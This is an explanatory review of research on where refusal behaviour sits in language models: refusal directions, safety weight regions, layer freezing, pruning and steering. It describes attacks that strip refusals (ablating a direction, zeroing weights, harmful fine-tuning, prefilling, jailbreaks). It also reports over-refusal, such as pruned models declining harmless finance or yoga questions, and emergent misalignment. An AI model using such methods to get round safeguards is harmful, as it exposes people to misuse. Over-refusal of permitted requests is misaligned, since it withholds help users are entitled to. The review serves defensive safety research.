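When the researchers removed the direction at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

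Researchers can also build the same removal into the weights. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, a modified Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. A similarly modified Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when the researchers left out its standard safety instructions, but with 22.6% when they included them, so its refusals did not depend on that direction alone.

Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that many directions, forming a cone, can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, and a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, vague requests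 and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has a different direction, but steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

A second account locates refusal in individual weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models by multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it and ignoring the sign. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. The researchers scored each weight once on examples of refusals and once on ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary tasks.

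The weights linked to refusal made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse from 0% to over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on six ordinary tests. Freezing them during fine-tuning protected refusals only against small changes to the model. Wei and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was creating new routes around the frozen weights.

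SafeLayer, a method from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), selects a band of whole neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, which the developer then freezes during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method selects the band in two stages. The first compares the model's activations for pairs of questions, either two harmless ones or one harmless and one harmful. Both kinds of pair look equally similar in the early layers, but their similarity differs in the middle layers. The second stage sets the exact edges of the band by scaling the weights of different layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process?"

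In the most recent account, *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had received safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other and counted its refusals. In their largest test, on 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model refused, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention weights produced eight. MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention in these models, which could explain part of the difference. Copying the MLP weights also caused over-refusal, with the model declining 33 of 100 harmless requests.

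Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination of blocks, once on each of three test sets for each of the two pairs of models. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but not always with a clear lead in refusals. In the test with 100 requests, copying this block alone produced 13 refusals, and copying the next best produced 11. In one search no single block produced any refusals, so the choice depended on which block gave more answers that were safe without being refusals. The blocks' effects also weren't additive. Copying the best six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals, three more than copying all seven.

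### Is there a part that does only safety?

Locking a model's safety behaviour is useful only if the rest of the model remains trainable. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models, with about one to seven billion parameters each, for a subspace that governs only safety. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference, which some published defences treat as the directions of safety.

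The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. The mathematics training improved accuracy more than it did when they kept the same amount of change along random directions. Likewise, the harmful training made the models more harmful. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

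Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse with a dataset that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. They found no better candidate in the activations, where harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping regions.

This is compatible with the finding that one direction can turn refusals off, because removing a direction can stop a behaviour even if the behaviour also depends on many other things. But it means that shielding the small sensitive subspace Springer and colleagues described could also block much of what a customer wants the model to learn.

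### Do different searches find the same region?

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a genuine safety region. Reliability means that changing the region changes how safely the model answers harmful requests. Locality means that changing it leaves other abilities alone. Convergent identifiability means that different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region. The first two are close to the tests of effect and specificity, and earlier studies had checked both to some extent, but none had properly checked convergent identifiability.

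The team applied each of four published methods, one of which has two versions, to ten datasets. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the number of weights that all the regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two regions of 100 weights share 60, together they contain 140 different weights, so the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

The same measure is much stricter with ten regions than with two. Suppose ten regions each have 100 weights, of which 60 are shared by all ten and 40 are unique to that region. Any two regions still score 60/140, or 0.43. But all ten together contain 60 + 10 × 40 = 460 different weights, so they score 60/460, or 0.13.

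| Method | What it selects | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap without weights used in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a LoRA add-on | 0.39–0.45, but 0.01 in one model | 0.08–0.09, but 0.001 in one model |
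| SafeLayer | Whole layers | Could not be reproduced | Could not be reproduced |

Wei and colleagues used two versions of the method, SNIP and Wanda. Apart from the one outlier, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Li and colleagues call this low to moderate, and say that a true safety region should score 1. That seems a little harsh, because the searches are clearly finding some of the same weights. When SNIP selected 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.29 across ten datasets. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.005, and ten would score far less.

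The last column is more worrying. When the researchers removed weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, agreement fell sharply, from 0.62 to 0.16 for SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B. Much of what the searches agree on is therefore weights that the model needs for other work. A developer would most like to freeze the weights that serve only safety, but which weights a search identifies as safety-only depends heavily on the harmful requests the developer used.

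Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work, because nine of the ten datasets for each method came from the same collection. When the team added the datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the last dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3% if it came from that collection, but by 23.7% if it was the original paper's.

SafeLayer's first stage worked on all ten datasets, and the gap between harmful and harmless questions appeared in much the same layers each time. For the second stage, the original code for counting refusals was not public, so Li and colleagues wrote their own, using a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human. They could not reproduce the published edges of the band, and different sets of questions gave different edges. For Llama 2, refusal counts peaked when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. The middle layers probably do matter for telling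 harmful questions from harmless ones, but the method doesn't reliably show which layers to freeze.

Li and colleagues present their results as a consistency check and do not say that the methods never work. Protecting an imprecisely located region might still be worthwhile if it preserved the model's refusals.

### Freezing more than half of the network

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models initially refused between 91% and 100% of harmful test requests. Fine-tuning them with LoRA on 100 harmful examples cut their refusal rates to 6% or less.

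The researchers first tested whether the damaged models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged models' activations. It scored between 0.75 and 0.995, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. This fits the view of Guo and colleagues that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact. But similar classifiers did almost as well on base models that had never had refusal training, scoring 0.91–0.94 against 0.95–0.98 for the trained versions. This ability comes mostly from pretraining, so its survival is weak evidence about the state of the refusal mechanism.

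To locate the damage, the team ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's for the prompt and every token of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then finished the computation. This resembles causal tracing, but with a damaged model instead of a corrupted prompt.

Refusals came back suddenly as the replacement moved deeper. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Replacing the activations at layer 12 brought the refusal rate to at most 5%, while replacing them at layer 15 brought it to between 77% and 91%. Lee and colleagues looked for the shallowest layer at which a replacement restored at least half of the refusals that could be restored. This recovery point was layer 15 in all three runs.

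Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above 15, yet those layers still produced refusals when they received the original activations. If the important damage is in the lower layers, a defender should be able to preserve refusals by keeping those layers unchanged.

So the researchers froze layers 0 to 17, more than half of the network, and trained only the rest on the same 100 harmful examples. Llama refused between 0% and 1% of harmful requests afterwards, no better than with nothing frozen. They froze each of the other five models up to or near its own recovery point, and after the same training none refused more than 3% of harmful requests.

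They then repeated the replacement experiment on the new damaged Llama. The recovery point had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. It had to be above layer 17, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models and replacing their activations changes nothing, but it was about ten layers higher than the minimum, layer 18. In the other models it moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen part. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama, it stayed at 15. Training apparently damages the usual layers unless they are frozen, in which case it damages others.

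### Why restoring refusals differs from protecting them

The replacement experiment shows where one particular attack broke the refusals. A defence has to cover every place where an attack could break them, including places the first attack left undamaged. Similarly, replacing a blown fuse can show why a lamp went out, but locking the fuse box will not keep the lamp on if someone cuts the cord.

The structure of a transformer makes refusals hard to protect. A refusal depends on every layer from the one that processes the request to the one that produces the first word, and each layer can override what came before. Hase and colleagues found that a fact could be changed almost anywhere in the network, and something similar seems to hold for refusals. This also explains why localisation has been much more useful for removing refusals, which requires disrupting only one point in the sequence,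 than for protecting them.

Choosing different layers to freeze doesn't solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues left only the bottom four layers open to training, refusals fell to 32% or less in all six models, and an automatic judge rated 50–95% of the answers unsafe. Freezing only a band in the middle of the network leaves those layers open. When only the top four were open, refusals fell to 16% or less in five models, though OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of requests. When only the top layer was open, OLMo-2-13B kept 90–96% of its refusals and gave no answers that the judge rated unsafe. Freezing the other 39 layers protected this model, but a customer who can train only one layer may not be able to teach it much.

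The team also retested SafeLayer on the four models with published bands. They froze those bands and trained all the other layers fully, as the original method does, using 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, about the same as when the team froze an equally wide band elsewhere. The original tests had used ordinary instructions or data containing a hidden trigger, so both sets of results can be correct. A defence that works against the data used in its original tests can still fail against openly harmful data.

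These attacks all used the same collection of harmful examples, covered the full series of frozen boundaries only for Llama, and included no models larger than 14 billion parameters. But if a defence fails against 100 examples from a public dataset, we would need a good reason to trust it against more.

### What freezing does achieve

Freezing worked much better when there were few harmful examples. With five examples, an unprotected Llama refused at most 5% of harmful requests, while the version with layers 0 to 17 frozen refused 91–96%, about as many as the original model. A version with the same number of layers frozen at the other end of the network refused only 16–24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number. The protection still held with ten examples but was gone by 25.

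Freezing protected OLMo-2-7B for longer. After 25 harmful examples, the frozen version refused 95–98% of requests, compared with 10–18% without freezing. Two other models kept some of their refusals after the same number of examples. Results for the remaining two were inconclusive, because the attack failed on one even without freezing, and freezing the wrong layers worked almost as well on the other.

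A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer is more likely to meet a few bad examples in a large harmless dataset. Lee and colleagues imitated this with 100 training examples, of which some were harmful:

| Harmful share of the data | Llama's refusals, nothing frozen | Llama's refusals, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The frozen model still learned the customer's task, though slightly less well. Freezing is a useful precaution with little downside for a provider that already screens training data but worries that some harmful examples get through. It does not protect against a customer who can add more harmful examples.

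Counting refusals also understates the benefit of freezing, even at 100 examples. Lee and colleagues used a second model, Llama Guard, to rate each answer as safe or unsafe. For all six models, it rated a smaller share of answers unsafe when the layers up to the recovery point had been frozen. The unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63% for OLMo-2-13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% for Llama. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network usually made little difference.

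The two measures disagree because a model can give a harmless answer without saying "I cannot". Of 1,800 answers from the frozen models, 535 (30%) contained no standard refusal phrase but were rated safe, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Almost all of these 535 answers were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. When asked to teach people how to bully others online, one model answered that "it's best to be respectful and kind". Someone who only searched for refusal phrases would have counted this answer as a successful attack.

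### Removing the damage afterwards

A provider could also let the training run and then undo the part that did the harm. With LoRA, the change to each grid of weights is a sum of simple pieces, at most 16 in these experiments. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds these pieces and sorts them by size. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from each grid. This method requires a copy of the original model but no knowledge of the harmful data.

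After short training runs that changed only the attention weights of four models, the repair brought refusals back to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random pieces never brought refusals above 26%, but the comparison is not quite fair because random pieces are also smaller. The repaired models did not refuse more harmless requests than the originals.

How well the repair worked depended on how the attack was trained. On Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusals in the standard case. That fell to 74% when the training also changed the MLP weights, and to 35% when that training ran for eight passes through the data instead of three. Both are ordinary choices that any customer might make. Attackers who know how a repair works can also train the model so that the repair fails.

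It is also unclear how much of the customer's own training survives the repair. On mixed data, the smallest repair that worked kept 98% of the improvement in the probabilities the model gave to reference answers. But it kept only 28% of the improvement in how closely the model's own answers matched the references, which a customer would care about more.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from these failures, for anyone who wants to turn a finding about location into a defence.

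1. **Tell the attacker.** Test the defence against someone who knows how it works. Both freezing and the repair did well in easier tests and failed this one.
2. **Report a range.** Give the amount of harmful data at which the defence stops working, as well as the amounts at which it holds. For freezing on Llama, it holds at ten examples and fails by 25.
3. **Test harmless requests too.** In one experiment the researchers added the original refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model. It then refused 98% of harmful requests, which looks like a complete repair, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
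4. **Compare with a simple control of the same size.** One repair kept only the part of the fine-tuning change that lay along supposed safety directions. Against attacks designed to get around the earlier repair, shrinking the whole change by the same amount worked just as well, so the choice of directions had added nothing. Against ordinary attacks the directions did help.
5. **Give the defender something to observe.** A provider needs to know when a repair has failed. The researchers built a detector that looks at how evenly a change is spread over its pieces, and set it to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It caught three of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, with no attempt to hide.

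## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Refusals are hard to protect because training can break them at many points in the network. A developer could instead weaken the model's harmful abilities, so that even without refusals it couldn't write a useful harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues tried this by setting a tiny share of a model's weights to zero. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a harmful ability can be separated from the rest of a model, though the separation is less clean than it appears from the headline figures.

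The project began with the question of whether models understand harm. In a February talk, Orgad (2026) asked whether they represent harm as a single concept, covering both building weapons and writing malware, or merely repeat refusals learned in training. If harm is a single concept, the weights behind harmful answers should be much the same for different kinds of harm and largely separate from those used for ordinary tasks.

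### Choosing what to cut

The method has five steps:

1. **Collect harmful answers.** The researchers removed a model's refusals and had it answer 412 harmful requests.
2. **Score every weight on those answers.** As in the search by Wei and colleagues, the score is the weight times the gradient (slope) of the loss, but here it keeps its sign.
3. **Score every weight on ordinary tasks.** They did the same with 412 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign of the score.
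4. **Exclude the useful weights.** From the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, they struck out any that also ranked high on ordinary tasks.
5. **Set the remainder to zero.**

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4, so its score is −0.2. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, which changes the loss by about −0.5 × −0.4, or +0.2. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write the harmful answer, so this weight was helping to produce it. If the gradient were +0.4, the score would be +0.2, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely.

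The two scores would be equal without their signs. Orgad and colleagues found that the sign mattered a great deal, and that pruning weights with large positive scores made models more harmful. They ignored the sign only for ordinary tasks, where they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence.

The score is an estimate for each weight separately, so it can't predict the effect of removing tens of thousands of weights together. The researchers therefore tested many cut-offs. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, excluding any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary tasks. In each model, this method selected only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights for removal.

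### How much harm remained

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone with a harmful aim. They used one collection of requests to choose the weights and tested the models on 150 requests from another.

These models refuse most harmful requests anyway, so the informative tests are those in which someone attacks them. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Pruning cut Llama's score under this attack from 0.55 to 0.04, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen from 0.17 to 0.00. It also helped against other attacks:

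| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 examples of harmful compliance in the prompt | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Translated requests with a known jailbreak prompt | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Text found by automated search, added to the request | 0.28 → 0.00 | Attack failed without pruning | Attack failed without pruning |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless dataset | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

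The last row is encouraging for companies that fine-tune models on their own data, because Dolly is one of the datasets that weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments. But the benefit was much smaller for the largest model.

General ability fell a little. Accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen. Average accuracy on a group of standard language tests dropped by four or five percentage points.

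Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones reduced harmfulness, but by less, and did more damage to Llama's ability to follow instructions. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports large reductions in unsafe answers with a different scoring method, which uses no gradients and needs only modest hardware.

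The hardest test combined prefilling with a separate round of pruning to remove refusals. Without that step, a pruned model might score well only because it refused more readily. On requests from the collection used to choose the weights, harmfulness still fell by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the Qwen models, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points.

The drop was smaller on the 150 new requests, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller Qwen scored 0.13 after pruning, but the larger one still scored 0.46. Someone who can remove the refusals and write the start of the answer can therefore recover a good part of the harmful ability in two of the three models.

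Orgad said that when the attack failed, some pruned models wrote long refusals and then fell into a loop, while others produced gibberish. This happened only with harmful requests, and the models stayed coherent on other subjects.

### Few weights, spread widely

A small set of weights could still be scattered throughout a network, so Orgad and colleagues checked whether pruning only a band of neighbouring layers would have the same effect as pruning the whole model. They tried each half of the network, divided any half that worked, and kept narrowing the band until the effect disappeared.

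For refusals, the search ended with a band of five to seven layers, or 11–16% of the network. In Llama, the band was layers 11 to 15, and pruning the refusal weights in only those layers removed refusals about as well as pruning them throughout the network.

The weights behind harmful answers were spread across many layers. In Llama, the researchers had to prune these weights in a band of 16 layers, half the network, to match the full effect. Pruning them in the best band of eight layers lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the two Qwen models, even pruning them in half the layers did not match the full effect.

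This makes the finding harder to use than the tiny percentage suggests, because a developer can't remove the harmful ability by taking out one layer or detect its return by monitoring a single one.

### Does one cut cover several kinds of harm?

Pruning weights chosen using one category of harmful answers also reduced harmful answers in other categories. This is useful because a developer can never collect examples of every possible misuse. Any two harmful categories also shared more of their top-ranked weights with each other than either did with trivia questions.

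This does not necessarily conflict with the low-to-moderate overlap that Li and colleagues found between safety regions chosen from different datasets. Those regions mostly concern how a model refuses, whereas Orgad and colleagues looked for weights used to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues found an overlap below 0.033 between every pair of their own weight sets for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm. The two searches also differed in scale, since in some comparisons Li and colleagues selected the top 3% of each grid of weights, at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed.

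A fix can also transfer between categories even if the searches for each category select different weights. Suppose every harmful answer depends on three groups of weights, A, B and C, and fails if any group is missing. A search based on malware might select A and B, while a search based on fraud selects B and C. The two selections share only one of the three groups, yet removing either selection would stop both kinds of answer.

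The control with the next-ranked weights shows something like this in real models. Pruning those weights while leaving the original set intact had an effect close to that of pruning the original set under prefilling. The difference grew under stronger attacks, so the two sets are not fully interchangeable.

Pruning therefore gives a developer the advantage that attackers had in the experiments on frozen layers, though only until someone trains the model again.

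### Safety training seems to create the separation

Pruning worked much less well on most models that had not been through safety training. When it was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points, it reduced harmfulness under prefilling by 92% in the finished Llama model but by only 48% in its base version.

The researchers could follow this process more closely in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness the researchers could achieve within the same limit.

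| Stage of training | Prefilling | Prefilling with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining on selected data | 46% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The right-hand column matters more. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning looked effective, but most of the benefit disappeared once refusals were removed, because pruning had mainly made the model more likely to refuse. The ability to write harmful text itself became separable only after training on pairs of answers.

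Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds refusals and later concentrates the harmful ability in fewer weights. If so, safety training changes models more deeply than their vulnerability to jailbreaks suggests. But the training stages differed in data and length as well as method, and the researchers say identifying the cause would require a controlled experiment. The base Qwen models fit this account less well, because pruning cut their harmfulness by more than 93% before any safety training. They already refused 40–48% of harmful requests, possibly because their pretraining text included examples of refusals.

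Under prefilling, the method worked better on larger Qwen models. The researchers could not separate the harmful ability from general ability in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. They could in the one with 7 billion, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and the separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. This gives some reason to hope that the method would work on much larger models, though the 32-billion-parameter model's poor result under the hardest attack is a reason for doubt.

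### Writing malware and explaining why it is dangerous

A model used for content moderation needs to recognise harmful content, not produce it. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested whether their pruned models could still identify whether a request was harmful and explain why.

Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. After pruning, Llama's average grade fell from 4.6 to 4.2, and the smaller Qwen's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The detection test included harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Llama still identified all the harmful ones but wrongly labelled 32% of the harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. Qwen got about 90% of each group right, down from nearly 100%.

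The researchers call this nearly full performance, which overstates how well Llama did on false alarms. Still, the loss is much smaller than the drop in harmful answers, so the two abilities don't depend on all the same weights. Llama seems to still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but with a different threshold for calling something harmful. Lee and colleagues saw a related shift after harmful fine-tuning, when their classifier's original threshold sorted at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests.

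The pruned models also refused almost every request that mentioned harm, including requests to explain it. Llama's refusal rate on such questions rose from 50% to 100%, and Qwen's from 1% to 99%. The researchers could measure the explanations only by supplying the opening words of each answer. A moderation company could do the same on its own servers, but an ordinary user would see a refusal.

Pruning the refusal weights instead left the models able to write harmful answers but made their explanations worse. The more aggressive version of this pruning lowered Qwen's average grade to 2.4. One reason it gave for objecting to a request for help with pirating software was that the phrase might refer to games about pirates. The models' understanding of harm therefore declined less when pruning removed harmful writing than when it removed refusals.

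### Harmless finance questions

Pruning had a serious side effect that the general tests of ability did not detect. Orgad and colleagues suspected that it might affect harmless questions on subjects where models often refuse, so they wrote ordinary questions about financial advice. Pruning raised the share of these questions that Llama refused from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share that received a full answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%.

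The Qwen models mostly kept answering, but they often apologised first. The smaller one did so in 73.0% of its replies and the larger in 45.9%, compared with none before pruning. A bank might tolerate the apologies, but it could hardly use the pruned Llama. Before anyone relies on this method, pruned models should be tested in the same way on other subjects close to those that models refuse, such as medicine or computer security.

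### The facts are still there

The researchers also tried to prune factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful requests. They could not remove the facts alone, because the model's ability to write harmful answers fell at roughly the same rate as its trivia accuracy.

Pruning has limited use against dangerous knowledge, because a pruned model probably still has most of the facts that a harmful answer would use. If someone asks for those facts one at a time in harmless-looking questions, there is little reason to expect the pruning to stop them. Orgad said in her talk that pruning does not make a model forget, and that she was not offering it as a defence against jailbreaks, though it might be the start of one.

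### Thirty harmful examples bring some of it back

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues noticed that many of the outputs had the form of a harmful answer without the substance. When they asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned Llama described the tool's features in detail, including the invented reviewers' names and photos. The pruned version gave the tool only a name and a one-sentence description.

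StrongREJECT's scores often didn't reflect the difference; it gave these two answers 0.95 and 0.81. In another case, the unpruned model wrote a poem praising the Holocaust and the pruned model wrote one condemning it, but StrongREJECT scored the condemnation as more harmful. The researchers therefore had another model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating for the unpruned models was 9. Ratings for the pruned models were lower, with many more between 1 and 4.

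Pruning therefore leaves an attacker with more work, at least after a small amount of training, but 30 examples are too few to show how much more. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) measures how many steps of full fine-tuning on harmful data it takes to break the safety training of small open-weight models. Ordinary versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen began complying with 80% of harmful requests after an average of 10, 17 and 25 steps, respectively. Specially prepared versions looked safer before the fine-tuning but reached the same level by step five. A low harmfulness score before an attack is therefore a poor guide to durability, and developers who want to rely on pruning would need to know how many steps it adds.

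### Pruning before narrow training

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. For each set, they used 1,000 examples to choose which weights to prune, then fine-tuned the pruned model on another 5,000.

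They asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions and counted answers that were coherent, badly misaligned and unrelated to the training subject. Pruning made such answers less common, while removing random weights did not. For instance, after training on bad medical advice, an unpruned Qwen told someone who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy.

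The pruned models still learned the bad advice. When the researchers tested the models on the same examples they had used to choose the weights, pruned and unpruned models gave bad advice on the training subject to almost the same degree. Pruning had limited the spread of the behaviour, which would help a company that unknowingly trained on flawed medical data, but its patients would still get the bad medical advice.

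The weights chosen for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with those chosen for trivia, so the spread of misalignment seems to depend partly on a shared mechanism. That mechanism is different from the one that produces harmful answers. Pruning models to prevent harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by much less than pruning for emergent misalignment did. A developer worried about both problems would need to prune separately for each, and pruning for emergent misalignment had its own side effects. The smaller Qwen became significantly worse at programming when the researchers chose weights from the extreme-sports examples.

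## Steering one behaviour without moving the others

Unlike pruning, which permanently removes weights, steering changes only the activations, so a developer can turn it up, down or off for each request. Ideally, steering would adjust one behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses, without affecting anything else. In most experiments other behaviours change too, though some recent methods can keep a few chosen ones nearly unchanged.

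### Adding a direction or projecting it out

Researchers usually find a direction as Arditi and colleagues found theirs for refusal, by subtracting the average activations for one group of prompts from the average for a contrasting group. If h is the list of activations for a token and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, there are two common ways to steer:

- **Adding** gives h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
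- **Projecting out** gives h − (h·v)v, which subtracts however much of h lies along v.

Suppose politeness corresponds to the direction (1, 0), refusal corresponds to (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (2, 1). Each behaviour's reading is the dot product of its direction with the activations, so both readings are 2 (for refusal, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2). Adding the politeness direction to the activations gives (3, 1), which raises politeness to 3 and refusal to 2.6. Projecting politeness out gives (0, 1), and refusal drops to 0.8. Refusal changes in both cases because its direction is not perpendicular to the politeness direction. A behaviour with the perpendicular direction (0, 1) would keep its reading of 1 throughout.

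Projecting a direction out of a model's activations can also push them to values the model does not normally produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model wrote nonsense as a result.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler method that intervenes only when a model's activations along a particular direction fall below a set minimum. This direction separates the model's usual helpful character from other characters it can play. In models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the method cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using those same tests, so the result may be slightly overstated.

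### Fewer needless refusals, more successful jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé check for side effects on unrelated abilities (general specificity), on closely related behaviours (control specificity), and on those related behaviours under unusual or hostile inputs (robust specificity).

They tested all three by steering four chat models, with two to eight billion parameters, to refuse fewer harmless requests. They compared five ways of finding a direction. They also gave each method examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, which provided some information about what to preserve.

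One method makes the direction for needless refusals perpendicular to the direction for justified ones. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama, it raised compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%. General knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, and the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. But the method lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.30 when known jailbreak prompts preceded the harmful requests.

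The same thing happened to some degree with every method and model:

| Model | Safety score under jailbreaks, no steering | Range across the five steering methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.55 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3B | 0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.60 | 0.44–0.50 |

Goyal and Daumé think this happens because a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one. They plotted the activations at one layer of Qwen and found that jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful ones did. Steering the model to answer more requests in that region would therefore make it answer more jailbroken ones too. This explanation fits the results, but a plot of one layer in one model isn't enough to confirm it.

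The problem extends beyond refusals. The researchers also steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. This worked, but the models became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

### Side effects as large as the intended effect

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each behaviour by a subspace of two directions instead of a single direction. The main behaviours were refusals of five kinds of request: those that are harmful, are sexually explicit, are deceptive or malicious, infringe copyright, or violate a platform's policy.

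The researchers projected out the subspace for one category and measured how far the model's choice between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" shifted in all five categories. The table gives the average shift in the log odds for the three smaller models. A shift of 4 changes the odds by a factor of about 55.

| Model | Effect on the chosen category | Average effect on the other four | Effect of removing random directions |
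|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

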